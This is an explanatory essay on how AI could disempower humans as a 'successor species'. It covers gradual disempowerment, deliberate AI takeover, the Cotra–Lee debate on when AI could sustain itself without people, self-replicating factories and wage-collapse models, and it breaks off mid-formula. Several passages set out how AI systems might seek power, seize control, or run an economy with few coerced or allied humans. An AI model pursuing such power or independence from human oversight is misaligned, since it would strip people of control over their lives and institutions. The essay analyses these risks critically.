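# Human disempowerment by a successor species: how economic and military dependence on AI could leave humans without control

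## What does it mean to say that AI could displace humans as a successor species?

Human disempowerment by a successor species is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the machines they run, take over humans' dominant place on Earth. People who worry about it usually start from the way humans displaced many other animal species, without ill will, by being better at getting land, food and energy. If AI systems and robots could one day produce, defend and reproduce themselves without human help, they might outcompete people in a similar way. People who had come to rely on them for food, income and protection might be unable to stop it. The idea is older than the electronic computer, but nobody has seen it happen, so the case for it is mostly an argument, with evidence that bears on its separate steps.

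### The argument, step by step

Authors put the argument together in different ways. Laid out in full, it has six premises:

1. AI systems and robots come to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people do, including managing, governing and fighting.
2. Competition pushes firms and states to hand this work to AI, along with the decisions that go with it.
3. People come to depend on AI for things they cannot do without, while the economy and the state need people less and less.
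4. The AI economy becomes able to sustain itself: machines mine, build, repair and power whatever the next machines require.
5. The aims of the AI systems, or the incentives of the institutions that run on them, move away from what people need.
6. People can no longer correct this, because they lack the leverage or the understanding, or because switching the machines off would ruin them.

Whether machines can do nearly all work is a technical question that also involves cost. Whether they could keep their own supply chain going is only partly technical. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, pointed out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that companies might build AI capable of running everything and still leave the power plants to human crews. The premise about competition is economic when the competitors are firms and political when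 they are states. Dependence is mainly economic, and the loss of any means of correction is mainly political. The premise about diverging aims is technical if the trouble lies in goals that an AI system picked up in training, and economic or political if it lies in what markets and governments reward.

The premises also depend on one another. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* uses an imaginary hammer company to illustrate competition. The boss likes the staff and has known their families for years, but a rival buys robots that work all night and never make mistakes. Customers want the cheapest hammer, so the boss must fire everyone or close. This conclusion follows only because the example assumes the strongest form of the first premise. If people were still better at even one part of making and selling hammers, the boss would have a commercial reason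 to keep some of them.

Someone who rejects the fourth premise can still accept much of the conclusion. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, as human rulers have usually depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Self-sufficiency matters for full displacement, in which AI systems continue without people. The fifth premise is harder to give up. If an economy of machines reliably gave people what they needed, people would be dependent on it and perhaps have little influence, but this would not obviously be a catastrophe.

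### Disempowerment and control

Disempowerment means that humans as a whole can no longer command resources or influence outcomes that matter to them. This definition follows *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. For example, a population might live comfortably on payments from an AI-run economy but have no say in where that economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people without influence keep their comforts only as long as whatever has influence keeps providing them.

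Formal authority is the legal right to decide, which differs from effective control, the practical ability to change what happens. Suppose a minister signs every order that an AI system drafts. If she cannot judge the orders and no longer employs anyone who could draft different ones, she has full authority but very little control. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in states, with humans remaining legally sovereign while the real decisions are made elsewhere. One cause is dependence, meaning how much people would lose, and for how long, if someone withdrew AI from an activity. A government may keep the right to switch a system off but find that the losses from doing so would be too great.

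AI systems could gain power without humans losing it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over others from the power to get things done. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other party loses by definition. But people can gain the power to get things done without others losing out. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and influential, and the patients gain too. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and equipment help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to seek the power to get things done. Anyone arguing that this would disempower humans also has to explain how the AI systems' gain would lead to a human loss. For instance, the systems might acquire scarce resources that people need, or use their abilities to control people.

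Bales then separates three losses that "disempowerment" can cover. Domination is AI exercising illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is people losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Relative disempowerment looks much like disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Bales finds various ways powerful AI could cause each of these losses, but concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

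### Three routes that people confuse

In a takeover, AI systems deliberately seize power from humans. Bales analyses this route, which requires AI systems that pursue their own goals and can defeat human resistance. Sceptics of AI risk often have this scenario in mind. In 2023, the AI scientist Yann LeCun called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, took it seriously.

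In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces humans in many small steps, without any plot to take power. Each step makes sense to whoever decides on it. For example, a firm automates its accounts department, or an army speeds up its targeting. Jay Chooi, the founder of Robocurve, a company that tracks what robots can do, told CBS News that AI could take over the world "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". Calling this process a takeover makes it easy to confuse with one in which AI seizes power.

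A small group of people might also use AI to seize power over everyone else. That group would have more control than anyone has ever had, so humans would strictly speaking still be in control, even though almost all of them would have lost the control they had.

The routes differ most in how much good engineering could do about them. Reliable methods for building aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its designers or users intend, would close off most of the takeover route. They would do much less about gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems may do exactly what their owners ask, and they might help a would-be dictator, who wants obedient machines. An objection to one route may therefore not apply to the other two. The routes can also combine. An AI system that sought power would have less left to seize if people had already put AI in charge of factories and armies. Rulers who no longer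 needed taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to stay democratic, as Jan Kulveit argued to CBS News.

### Why "species"?

Writers who describe AI as a successor species mean that machines could reproduce, would differ from one another, and would compete with people for resources. "Species" is a figure of speech here, because AI systems have no genes and do not mate. The argument does not require them to be alive or conscious.

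AI systems would reproduce by copying their software and by having machines build more machines. Software is already easy to copy, but making chips, power stations and robots still takes a great many people. Developers introduce variation by releasing new models, and customers keep some and abandon others. The resources at stake are those industry already competes for, such as energy, land and minerals. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the likely result to the fate of South America's marsupials after superior competitors arrived from the north.

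The comparison between AI and a rival species is weakest at present on selection. Human buyers decide which AI systems spread, which ought to favour systems that suit them, much as farmers have bred cattle to suit farmers. AI would closely resemble a rival species only if humans lost control of that selection, for example because AI-run firms came to do most of their business with each other.

### From Butler's letter to the present

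Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, compared machines to a successor species four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863, he traced machinery from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern and asked what creature would succeed man in ruling the earth. He answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped plants and animals.

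Butler expected people to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and thought they would probably live better for it. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for food, repairs and, above all, reproduction. That need would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he thought a remote prospect, but one that human interests were pushing towards. The letter is at least half a joke (it includes the hope of "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and Butler ends it by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. If they could not, he added, this would prove that their servitude had already begun. In 1935, The Press judged the letter the most notable of his contributions and noted that he later developed its ideas in his novel *Erewhon*.

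Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, gave the lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In that passage, Turing based his argument on the machines' superior thinking and did not mention human reliance on them.

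Bill Joy's (2000) *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine Wired, returned to the danger of relying on machines. It reprinted a passage that had troubled Joy when he read it in a preprint by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski supposed that intelligent machines could do everything better than people, but he did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily or machines to seize it wilfully. He thought that as society grew more complex, people would gradually let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. Eventually the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently, and the machines would be "in effective control". People would by then be so dependent on the machines that "turning them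 off would amount to suicide". If humans instead kept control of the machines, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to rule over masses whose work it no longer needed.

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly acknowledged that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". When he described the scenarios that worried him to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots, and he was at peace with the idea. In Kaczynski's account, people lose control by getting used to such changes. Joy's own fear was somewhat different. He worried that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, so that one robot could become many, unlike a bomb, which goes off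 only once.

The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues explains the drift more fully. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both sources of influence weaken, and people could lose their influence permanently even if no AI system schemes to take it. Unlike Kaczynski's version, this one doesn't require decisions to become too difficult for people to follow. People might understand what was happening to them but have no bargaining power left.

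In 2026, Cotra in effect returned to Butler's point about reproductive organs by asking when AI will be self-sufficient. By this she means that AI systems would have enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that today's systems clearly lack the necessary capabilities, but she thinks a self-sufficient population of "silicon descendants" might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* for the magazine Asterisk, believes it might never happen.

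## What would an AI economy need to run without people?

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" has already arrived tend to get stuck on vague definitions. Self-sufficiency is easier to picture because it means AI could keep a data centre running with no people alive to maintain it.

### The work people do for AI

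The most urgent job would be to keep the power on. Chips in a data centre need a constant supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they also need constant cooling. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, transformers fail, and roofs leak. People now handle all of this. In Cotra's scenario, AI systems would do it by operating swarms of robots, and they could never stop.

Maintenance would only preserve the existing AI systems. To make more copies, they could first compress themselves into smaller models, so that more would fit on the same chips. Eventually they could save no more space this way, and further growth would take more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz and turn it into silicon wafers. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, would make the wafers into chips, and other robots would put up buildings for the chips and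 power stations to run them. The robots would wear out, so the AI systems would also need factories for motors, bearings and sensors, and mines for the metals in them. In the longer term, they would have to find substitutes for whatever became scarce, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect the grid against geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take new science, well beyond what humans know.

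Some of these jobs could wait. If people vanished, AI systems might keep running for a while on spare chips and parts from broken machines. But each hardware failure would shrink that stock, so they would have to learn to make chips before it ran out.

### Closure

The mathematician John von Neumann proved, for an idealised model, that a machine can build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe his less formal version, in which a machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one by one, throws back any that it doesn't need yet, and joins the rest together. Finally, it copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. This looks easy because the spare parts are already there, but in a real economy something has to make them.

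Freitas and Zachary described a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon, designed by a team at a 1980 NASA summer study. A 100-ton "seed" would land, spend a year unpacking itself, and then make 100 tons of new machinery a year from lunar soil. Because the new machinery could also make machinery, output would double every year. In the simplest case, there would be N units after T working years, where T = 1 + log₂ N. After ten years, 512 units would be producing 51,200 tons a year.

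This growth depends on closure, the extent to which a factory can make everything it consists of. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, the team's published account, divides closure into matter, energy and information. The factory has to make all its own parts, generate enough power, and control every process without outside help. Earlier studies of space manufacturing without self-replication had concluded that 90 to 96% closure of matter was attainable. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", which were mostly light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

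A factory with 95% closure could make 95% of each new 100-ton unit, but the other five tons would have to come from Earth. As the number of factories doubled every year, the shipments would have to double too, reaching about 2,560 tons in the tenth year. If the shipments stopped, the factories couldn't finish any new units, and the existing ones would wear out.

The last few per cent are also the hardest to get. To fill a gap, designers add a machine, and that machine may contain parts the factory can't make either. Suppose making each part requires m new kinds of part on average. A factory that starts with n parts then needs n + nm + nm² + ..., which equals n/(1 − m) if m is below 1. If m is 0.5, the list of parts doubles; if m is 0.9, it grows tenfold. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends and the factory can't achieve closure.

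Raw materials present a similar problem. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of element n for one kilogram of product:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the factory can extract, which the team assumed was 0.93. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so a machine that was half iron would need about four kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The same soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a thousandth of the machine were copper, the factory would have to process about 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The element that requires the most soil sets the total, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil.

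*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) reports that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product gave more than 90% closure for every design examined. The amount needed for full closure depended heavily on the design. It was 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used 84 elements in the proportions of American industry. The paper concludes that importing the last 5 to 10% might often make more economic sense. Firms on Earth have built their supply chains to keep costs down rather than to keep the chains short. A machine economy might accept slower chips or cruder methods if they needed fewer inputs, so the length of today's supply chains somewhat overstates what machines would require.

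The NASA team pointed out that industry on Earth, taken as a whole, already makes all of its own machines, but people operate that industry. For an AI economy on Earth, the "vitamins", meaning the inputs it could not produce itself, would be human labour and human knowledge. Nobody in 1982 knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring the human contribution to a sector by asking how much output would fall if people stopped working in it. In farming, output would still fall by 100%. Farmers have far more machines than they had in the year 1000, but if nobody did any farm work, the tractors would stand idle and people would starve, as they would have then.

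Her three thresholds compare how much output a sector would lose without its people with how much it would lose without its AI systems. A sector reaches adequacy when the machines can produce something by themselves, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output rises if the people leave, as has happened in chess. A person paired with a computer can still draw against another computer by playing whatever move their own computer chooses, but the person contributes nothing and costs more to keep.

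The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra expects that farmers who gave up their machines would lose well over 90% of their yields. So in farming h is 100% and a is above 90%, and people depend heavily on machines that can't do anything without them. People could come to depend on AI in the same way long before it could operate without them.

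Cotra gets six milestones by applying the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, meaning the whole supply chain of chips, factories, equipment makers and power plants. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already. Parity could come a couple of years after that, and AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Progress would speed up so much that supremacy in research might follow within a year.

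Cotra builds on this to argue that AI systems from such a period could probably learn new skills, including how to mine, make chips and operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough machinery for it to control. At supremacy in production, people would be worse than useless at any task with a measurable physical result, and Cotra regards this stage as well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient. The weak point in her argument is that making the machinery would take time and money even with excellent designs.

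### How close is AI research to running without researchers?

When she wrote the post on thresholds, Cotra guessed that AI agents left to do AI research alone would get catastrophically stuck within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents might eventually make some progress while producing huge amounts of bad code. Adequacy, the point at which AI can only just do the research alone, could arrive without anyone noticing, because no company would hand over its research that early.

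Experiments have mostly measured whether AI makes people faster, not whether it can work without them. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes two randomised trials by METR. The first, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. The later one suggested a speedup, but problems with its method limit confidence in the result. AI tools have changed a great deal since the first trial, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software engineering tasks if the results are easy to check. It puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. However, much of research is hard to check, including the choice of which experiment to run.

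Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. The researchers rate each from 0 to 5 according to how far they think current AI automates it. These ratings are judgements, but over time they could show which tasks people still have to do. A high average rating would not mean that AI could do the research without people, just as 95% closure does not mean that a factory can reproduce, because the research would stop at any essential task AI could not do.

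### Robot hands and robot numbers

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about physical production. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and she expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent overall.

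Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that they needed more engineering and human maintenance than a low-margin business could easily pay for. Self-driving taxis also took years to go from software that handled 99% of cases to software that could do without a driver. These are fair examples of how long the last steps can take, but delivering lunch was never very profitable, and AI companies have much more to gain from faster chip production.

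Lee's main worry about humanoid robots is their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn this. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Cotra thinks poor software is a bigger obstacle than poor bodies.

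Some recent evidence supports her view. Clark's *Import AI 463* describes ENPIRE, a system from the chip company NVIDIA in which AI coding agents teach robot arms. The arms try a task, software scores the attempt and puts everything back in place, and the agents rewrite the program before the next try. With little human effort, the agents reached a 99% success rate at tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. However, the method needs tasks that software can score and reset. A robot repairing a burst pipe has no software to score its work or reset the pipe, and the pipe may be different every time.

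Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk, cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation used only about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. The limit seems to be data, which more robots in use could provide. That would help Cotra's case, but if Brooks is right, robots without a good sense of touch would mostly collect more data of the wrong kind. If robot bodies were good enough and only the software was lacking, companies could already use robots in ordinary jobs by having people control them remotely. Few companies do, which somewhat supports Lee, although the cost of the operators may also explain it.

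Estimates of humanoid robot sales and shipments differ widely. For 2025, The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports 7,000 sales, a count from the International Federation of Robotics that leaves out consumer and military robots. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) puts shipments at about 13,000, and Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* puts them at about 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that companies shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year before. For the same period, 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who counts more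 than 40,000 from China alone.

How the robots are used matters more here than which count is right. In Counterpoint Research's figures, more than 60% went into entertainment, research or data collection. Only 13% went into manufacturing, or fewer than 3,000 robots in six months. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were trying out humanoids in ones or tens per plant. By comparison, companies worldwide installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

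Cotra asked Lee whether one should simply extend the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production starts growing, but he thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion practical robots. The Straits Times cites a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling every year. At that pace, yearly production would reach 100 million around 2037. Cotra's forecast requires only millions of robots for an AI population of reasonable size, so the numbers alone don't rule it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects production to grow far faster. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI systems much more capable than people could convert car factories to make robots, as governments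 converted factories to make weapons in wartime, and create a robot economy in months.

Lee's point about durability is a stronger objection. The number of robots at work is roughly yearly production multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories made 1.2 million a year, there would eventually be 12 million at work if each lasted ten years, but only about 23,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs could extend their lives, but robots or people would have to do the repairing. A human body can work for decades, and it heals. Shipment counts don't measure durability, so production could rise steeply with very little progress towards self-sufficiency.

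### Chip factories and the last 1%

Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

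Cotra replied that if automating a worker's job is profitable, companies will train AI on what that worker knows while the worker is still there. She added that AI might also become good enough at learning that it could start from textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is a good answer to Lee's example, in which the experts vanish before anyone can learn from them, but it works only where recording what they know is profitable enough. Collier asked about the thousands of less glamorous components further up the supply chain, where the incentive may be weaker. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, so her answer again depends on whether such robots will be good enough.

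Lee and Cotra also disagreed about the incentive to automate chip factories. Lee supposed that most routine work there was already automatic, and that people remain because someone has to fix the machines in the middle of the night. Replacing them, he argued, would save their salaries but not necessarily make the factory faster. Cotra answered that AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their chips, so anything that helped to build more factories would be worth a lot. Neither had figures for how much of the work in TSMC's factories or in mines still needs people, so this part of the debate rests on guesses. Cotra called for a research project to find out.

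Lee expects most jobs to be almost, but not fully, automated. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the factory floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to buy a robot that can walk over and fetch them. Machines might then do 95 to 99% of a job while a person does the rest. Plans for "unmanned" factories have long included some human workers. Freitas and Zachary describe a 1970s Japanese study in which ten people would run a factory instead of about 750. They also mention a plant that Fujitsu FANUC was about to open, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention", with a supervisory staff of 100.

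This argument is about what firms will buy as long as they can hire people. No firm needs its factory to survive the death of every worker, so firms may never pay to automate the last 1% of the work, even if AI could do it. Whether people will remain cheap enough to hire is a separate question. Cotra expects firms to automate this last part too, since she thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate anything that AI can do faster and cheaper. In Planned Obsolescence she expects regulation, habit and physical obstacles to delay this by no more than a couple of years within the AI industry, although she admits that this is an open research problem. Lee's examples are a reason to think that a couple of years is too short, at least for scattered physical work such as replacing cables on telephone poles or connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

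### Machines that aren't robots

Both debaters allow that AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Lee argued that steel and plastic may never match a hand that heals after a cut. He compared robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects, although nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. He saw this as a reason for doubt, but Cotra took it as a hint that AI might skip robots and use something closer to biology. AI systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny machines that reproduce themselves. Her essay imagines these as similar to bacteria, copying themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

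Such machines would avoid the closure problem because they would need no ball bearings or lithography. Bacteria prove that something so small can reproduce itself from common materials, but not that anyone could design a version that runs AI software or builds power stations. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. The disagreement is about how quickly AI smarter than any person could invent completely new technology, and trends in robot production can't settle it. Cotra doesn't think one can be confident that this path is very unlikely, which is one reason slow progress in robotics would not entirely change her mind.

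They agree more about what to watch over the next two or three years. Both would look at how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are, and Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, Cotra would expect the robot path to take longer. Lee would see a rapid increase in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Progress in specialised robots would impress him less, because he expects them to keep needing people beside them. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the human share of the work.

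### How many people would the machines still need?

Cotra proposes measuring how many humans the AI population needs to keep going. She guesses the number is tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. She would like someone to map the whole stack, count the people in it, and track how the number changes. This count would be more useful than a date for full self-sufficiency because it could show change years before the number reached zero.

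Whether AI systems needed thousands of people or millions would matter a great deal. If they needed millions across many countries, they would need something like a functioning society, and any group that tried to seize power with them would have to keep those people fed and willing to work. A few thousand workers could be coerced, or could be volunteers who had sided with the AI. Cotra therefore thinks takeover becomes a more pressing concern once the number falls to thousands or hundreds. The number also indicates how much bargaining power people would have if they refused to work.

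The skills of these people matter as well as their number. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras on their heads and took instructions from it through earpieces. Lee thought AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hoped the people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of them, because someone has to be on site to fix a machine that breaks down at a mine in Chile, and the same is true of a vast number of other places.

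Arithmetic supports his view that it would be hard to get down to thousands of people. Suppose 20 million people are necessary now. If machines took over 99% of their work and the AI economy stayed the same size, it would still need 200,000 people. Getting down to 2,000 would require machines to take over 99.99% of the work. If the AI economy also grew a hundredfold, it would need 200,000 people even with 99.99% automation.

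The count could also become hard to determine just as it became important. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and many robots are working, but people still do odd jobs at many stages of production. Nobody would know for certain which of those people the machines could replace, and the only conclusive test would be for them all to stop working.

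## Could machines price people out of work, land and energy?

An AI economy that still needed millions of workers might have no use for billions of others. Those people would have little to sell but would have to buy food, land and energy in the same markets as the machines. Economists have mostly studied what would happen to these people's wages, and less often what would happen to the prices of the things they need.

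### Why automation has raised wages so far

Suppose a chair takes an hour of sawing and an hour of finishing. A carpenter who does both makes four chairs in an eight-hour day. If a machine does the sawing, she can spend the whole day finishing and complete eight. Her work is worth more because every chair still needs finishing before it can be sold. Automation mostly worked this way over the past two centuries. Machines took over some tasks, people moved to the remaining ones, and average wages rose.

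If a machine can also do the finishing, no employer will pay the carpenter more than it costs to have the machine do it. In the past she could have learned another trade. But artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, could do the other trades too, including any invented later. In economists' terms, people and machines would go from being complements to being substitutes. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that people would then have jobs only as long as they were cheaper than machines, and they expect machines to become cheaper eventually.

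### How wages could collapse early

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled a period when machines can do most tasks but not all. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing power a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity as well as people can, but none above it, and that level rises exponentially. New occupations don't protect workers from automation in this model, because they are new combinations of old tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the answer and judging it.

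Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers, with K and L both measured by how much work they can do. Labour stays scarce as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

While labour is scarce, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and they earn more than a machine costs. As Φ rises, people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually there are too many people for those tasks, and some have to go back to tasks that machines also do, where nobody will pay them more than a machine costs. Any employer can then hire these workers at that wage, so all wages fall to that level.

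Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines can do 61% of tasks and the ratio of capital to labour is 4.6. If the stock of machines never grew, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks. Their formula gives a wage, in the model's units, of 1.40 at the start, 1.17 when machines can do 70% of tasks, 0.62 at 80% and 0.50 at 82%. At that point, workers would have lost almost two-thirds of their pay even though machines still couldn't do 18% of tasks, while total output would have grown by about 30%.

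But people would build more machines as machines became more useful, and the extra machines would push wages back up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there are always some tasks too complex for machines, then with the paper's numbers, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. At faster rates, wages drop to the floor and stay there.

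The paper simulates four futures:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | They collapse after about three years |
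| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some tasks stay out of reach | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Korinek and Suh took the five and 20 years from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the dates are not forecasts. Their more useful result is that wages can collapse even if some jobs always need people. Such a collapse might be temporary, as in the fourth scenario, but people without savings could hardly support themselves for the nine years it would last.

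The model also has one representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When its wages collapse, it still gets richer because it collects what the machines earn. Most real workers don't own the machines that might replace them. When Korinek and Suh give workers different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation devalues the work of most others.

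### What a replaceable worker is worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. He suggests that supplementary work includes arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

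Computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work stays entirely human, because people do it for so little that replacing them would waste compute. In either case, a worker can't earn more than the value of the compute that would replace her. If it took $3 worth of compute to do an hour of bookkeeping, a bookkeeper would earn at most $3 an hour. She would still earn something, since compute is never free, but her pay would stop rising with the economy.

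As compute grew, wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even on the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would then contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But on the same figures, today's computers perform about 10²¹, so human brains together still have at least tens of thousands of times more computing power, and the model's long run may be very far off.

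Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, they would stay in the AI economy only if it paid them at least as well.

This need not contradict Korinek and Suh, because the two papers compare the future with different pasts. Restrepo starts from an economy without any compute, in which people do everything. The wage floor in Korinek and Suh's model is also what a person could produce with no machines. Workers today earn far more than that because machines already do much of the work around them, so they could lose most of their pay without disproving Restrepo's result.

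The AI-free zone's farms and workshops would also need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his argument breaks down if they have to compete with the AI economy for these. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply. He also argues that because people own the land as well as their labour, their combined income from wages and land would still rise. That is true of people as a group, but tenants would not gain from higher rents.

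### Wages that don't cover food

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Barnett (2025) guesses that human wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence (the least a person needs to stay alive) within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

He uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

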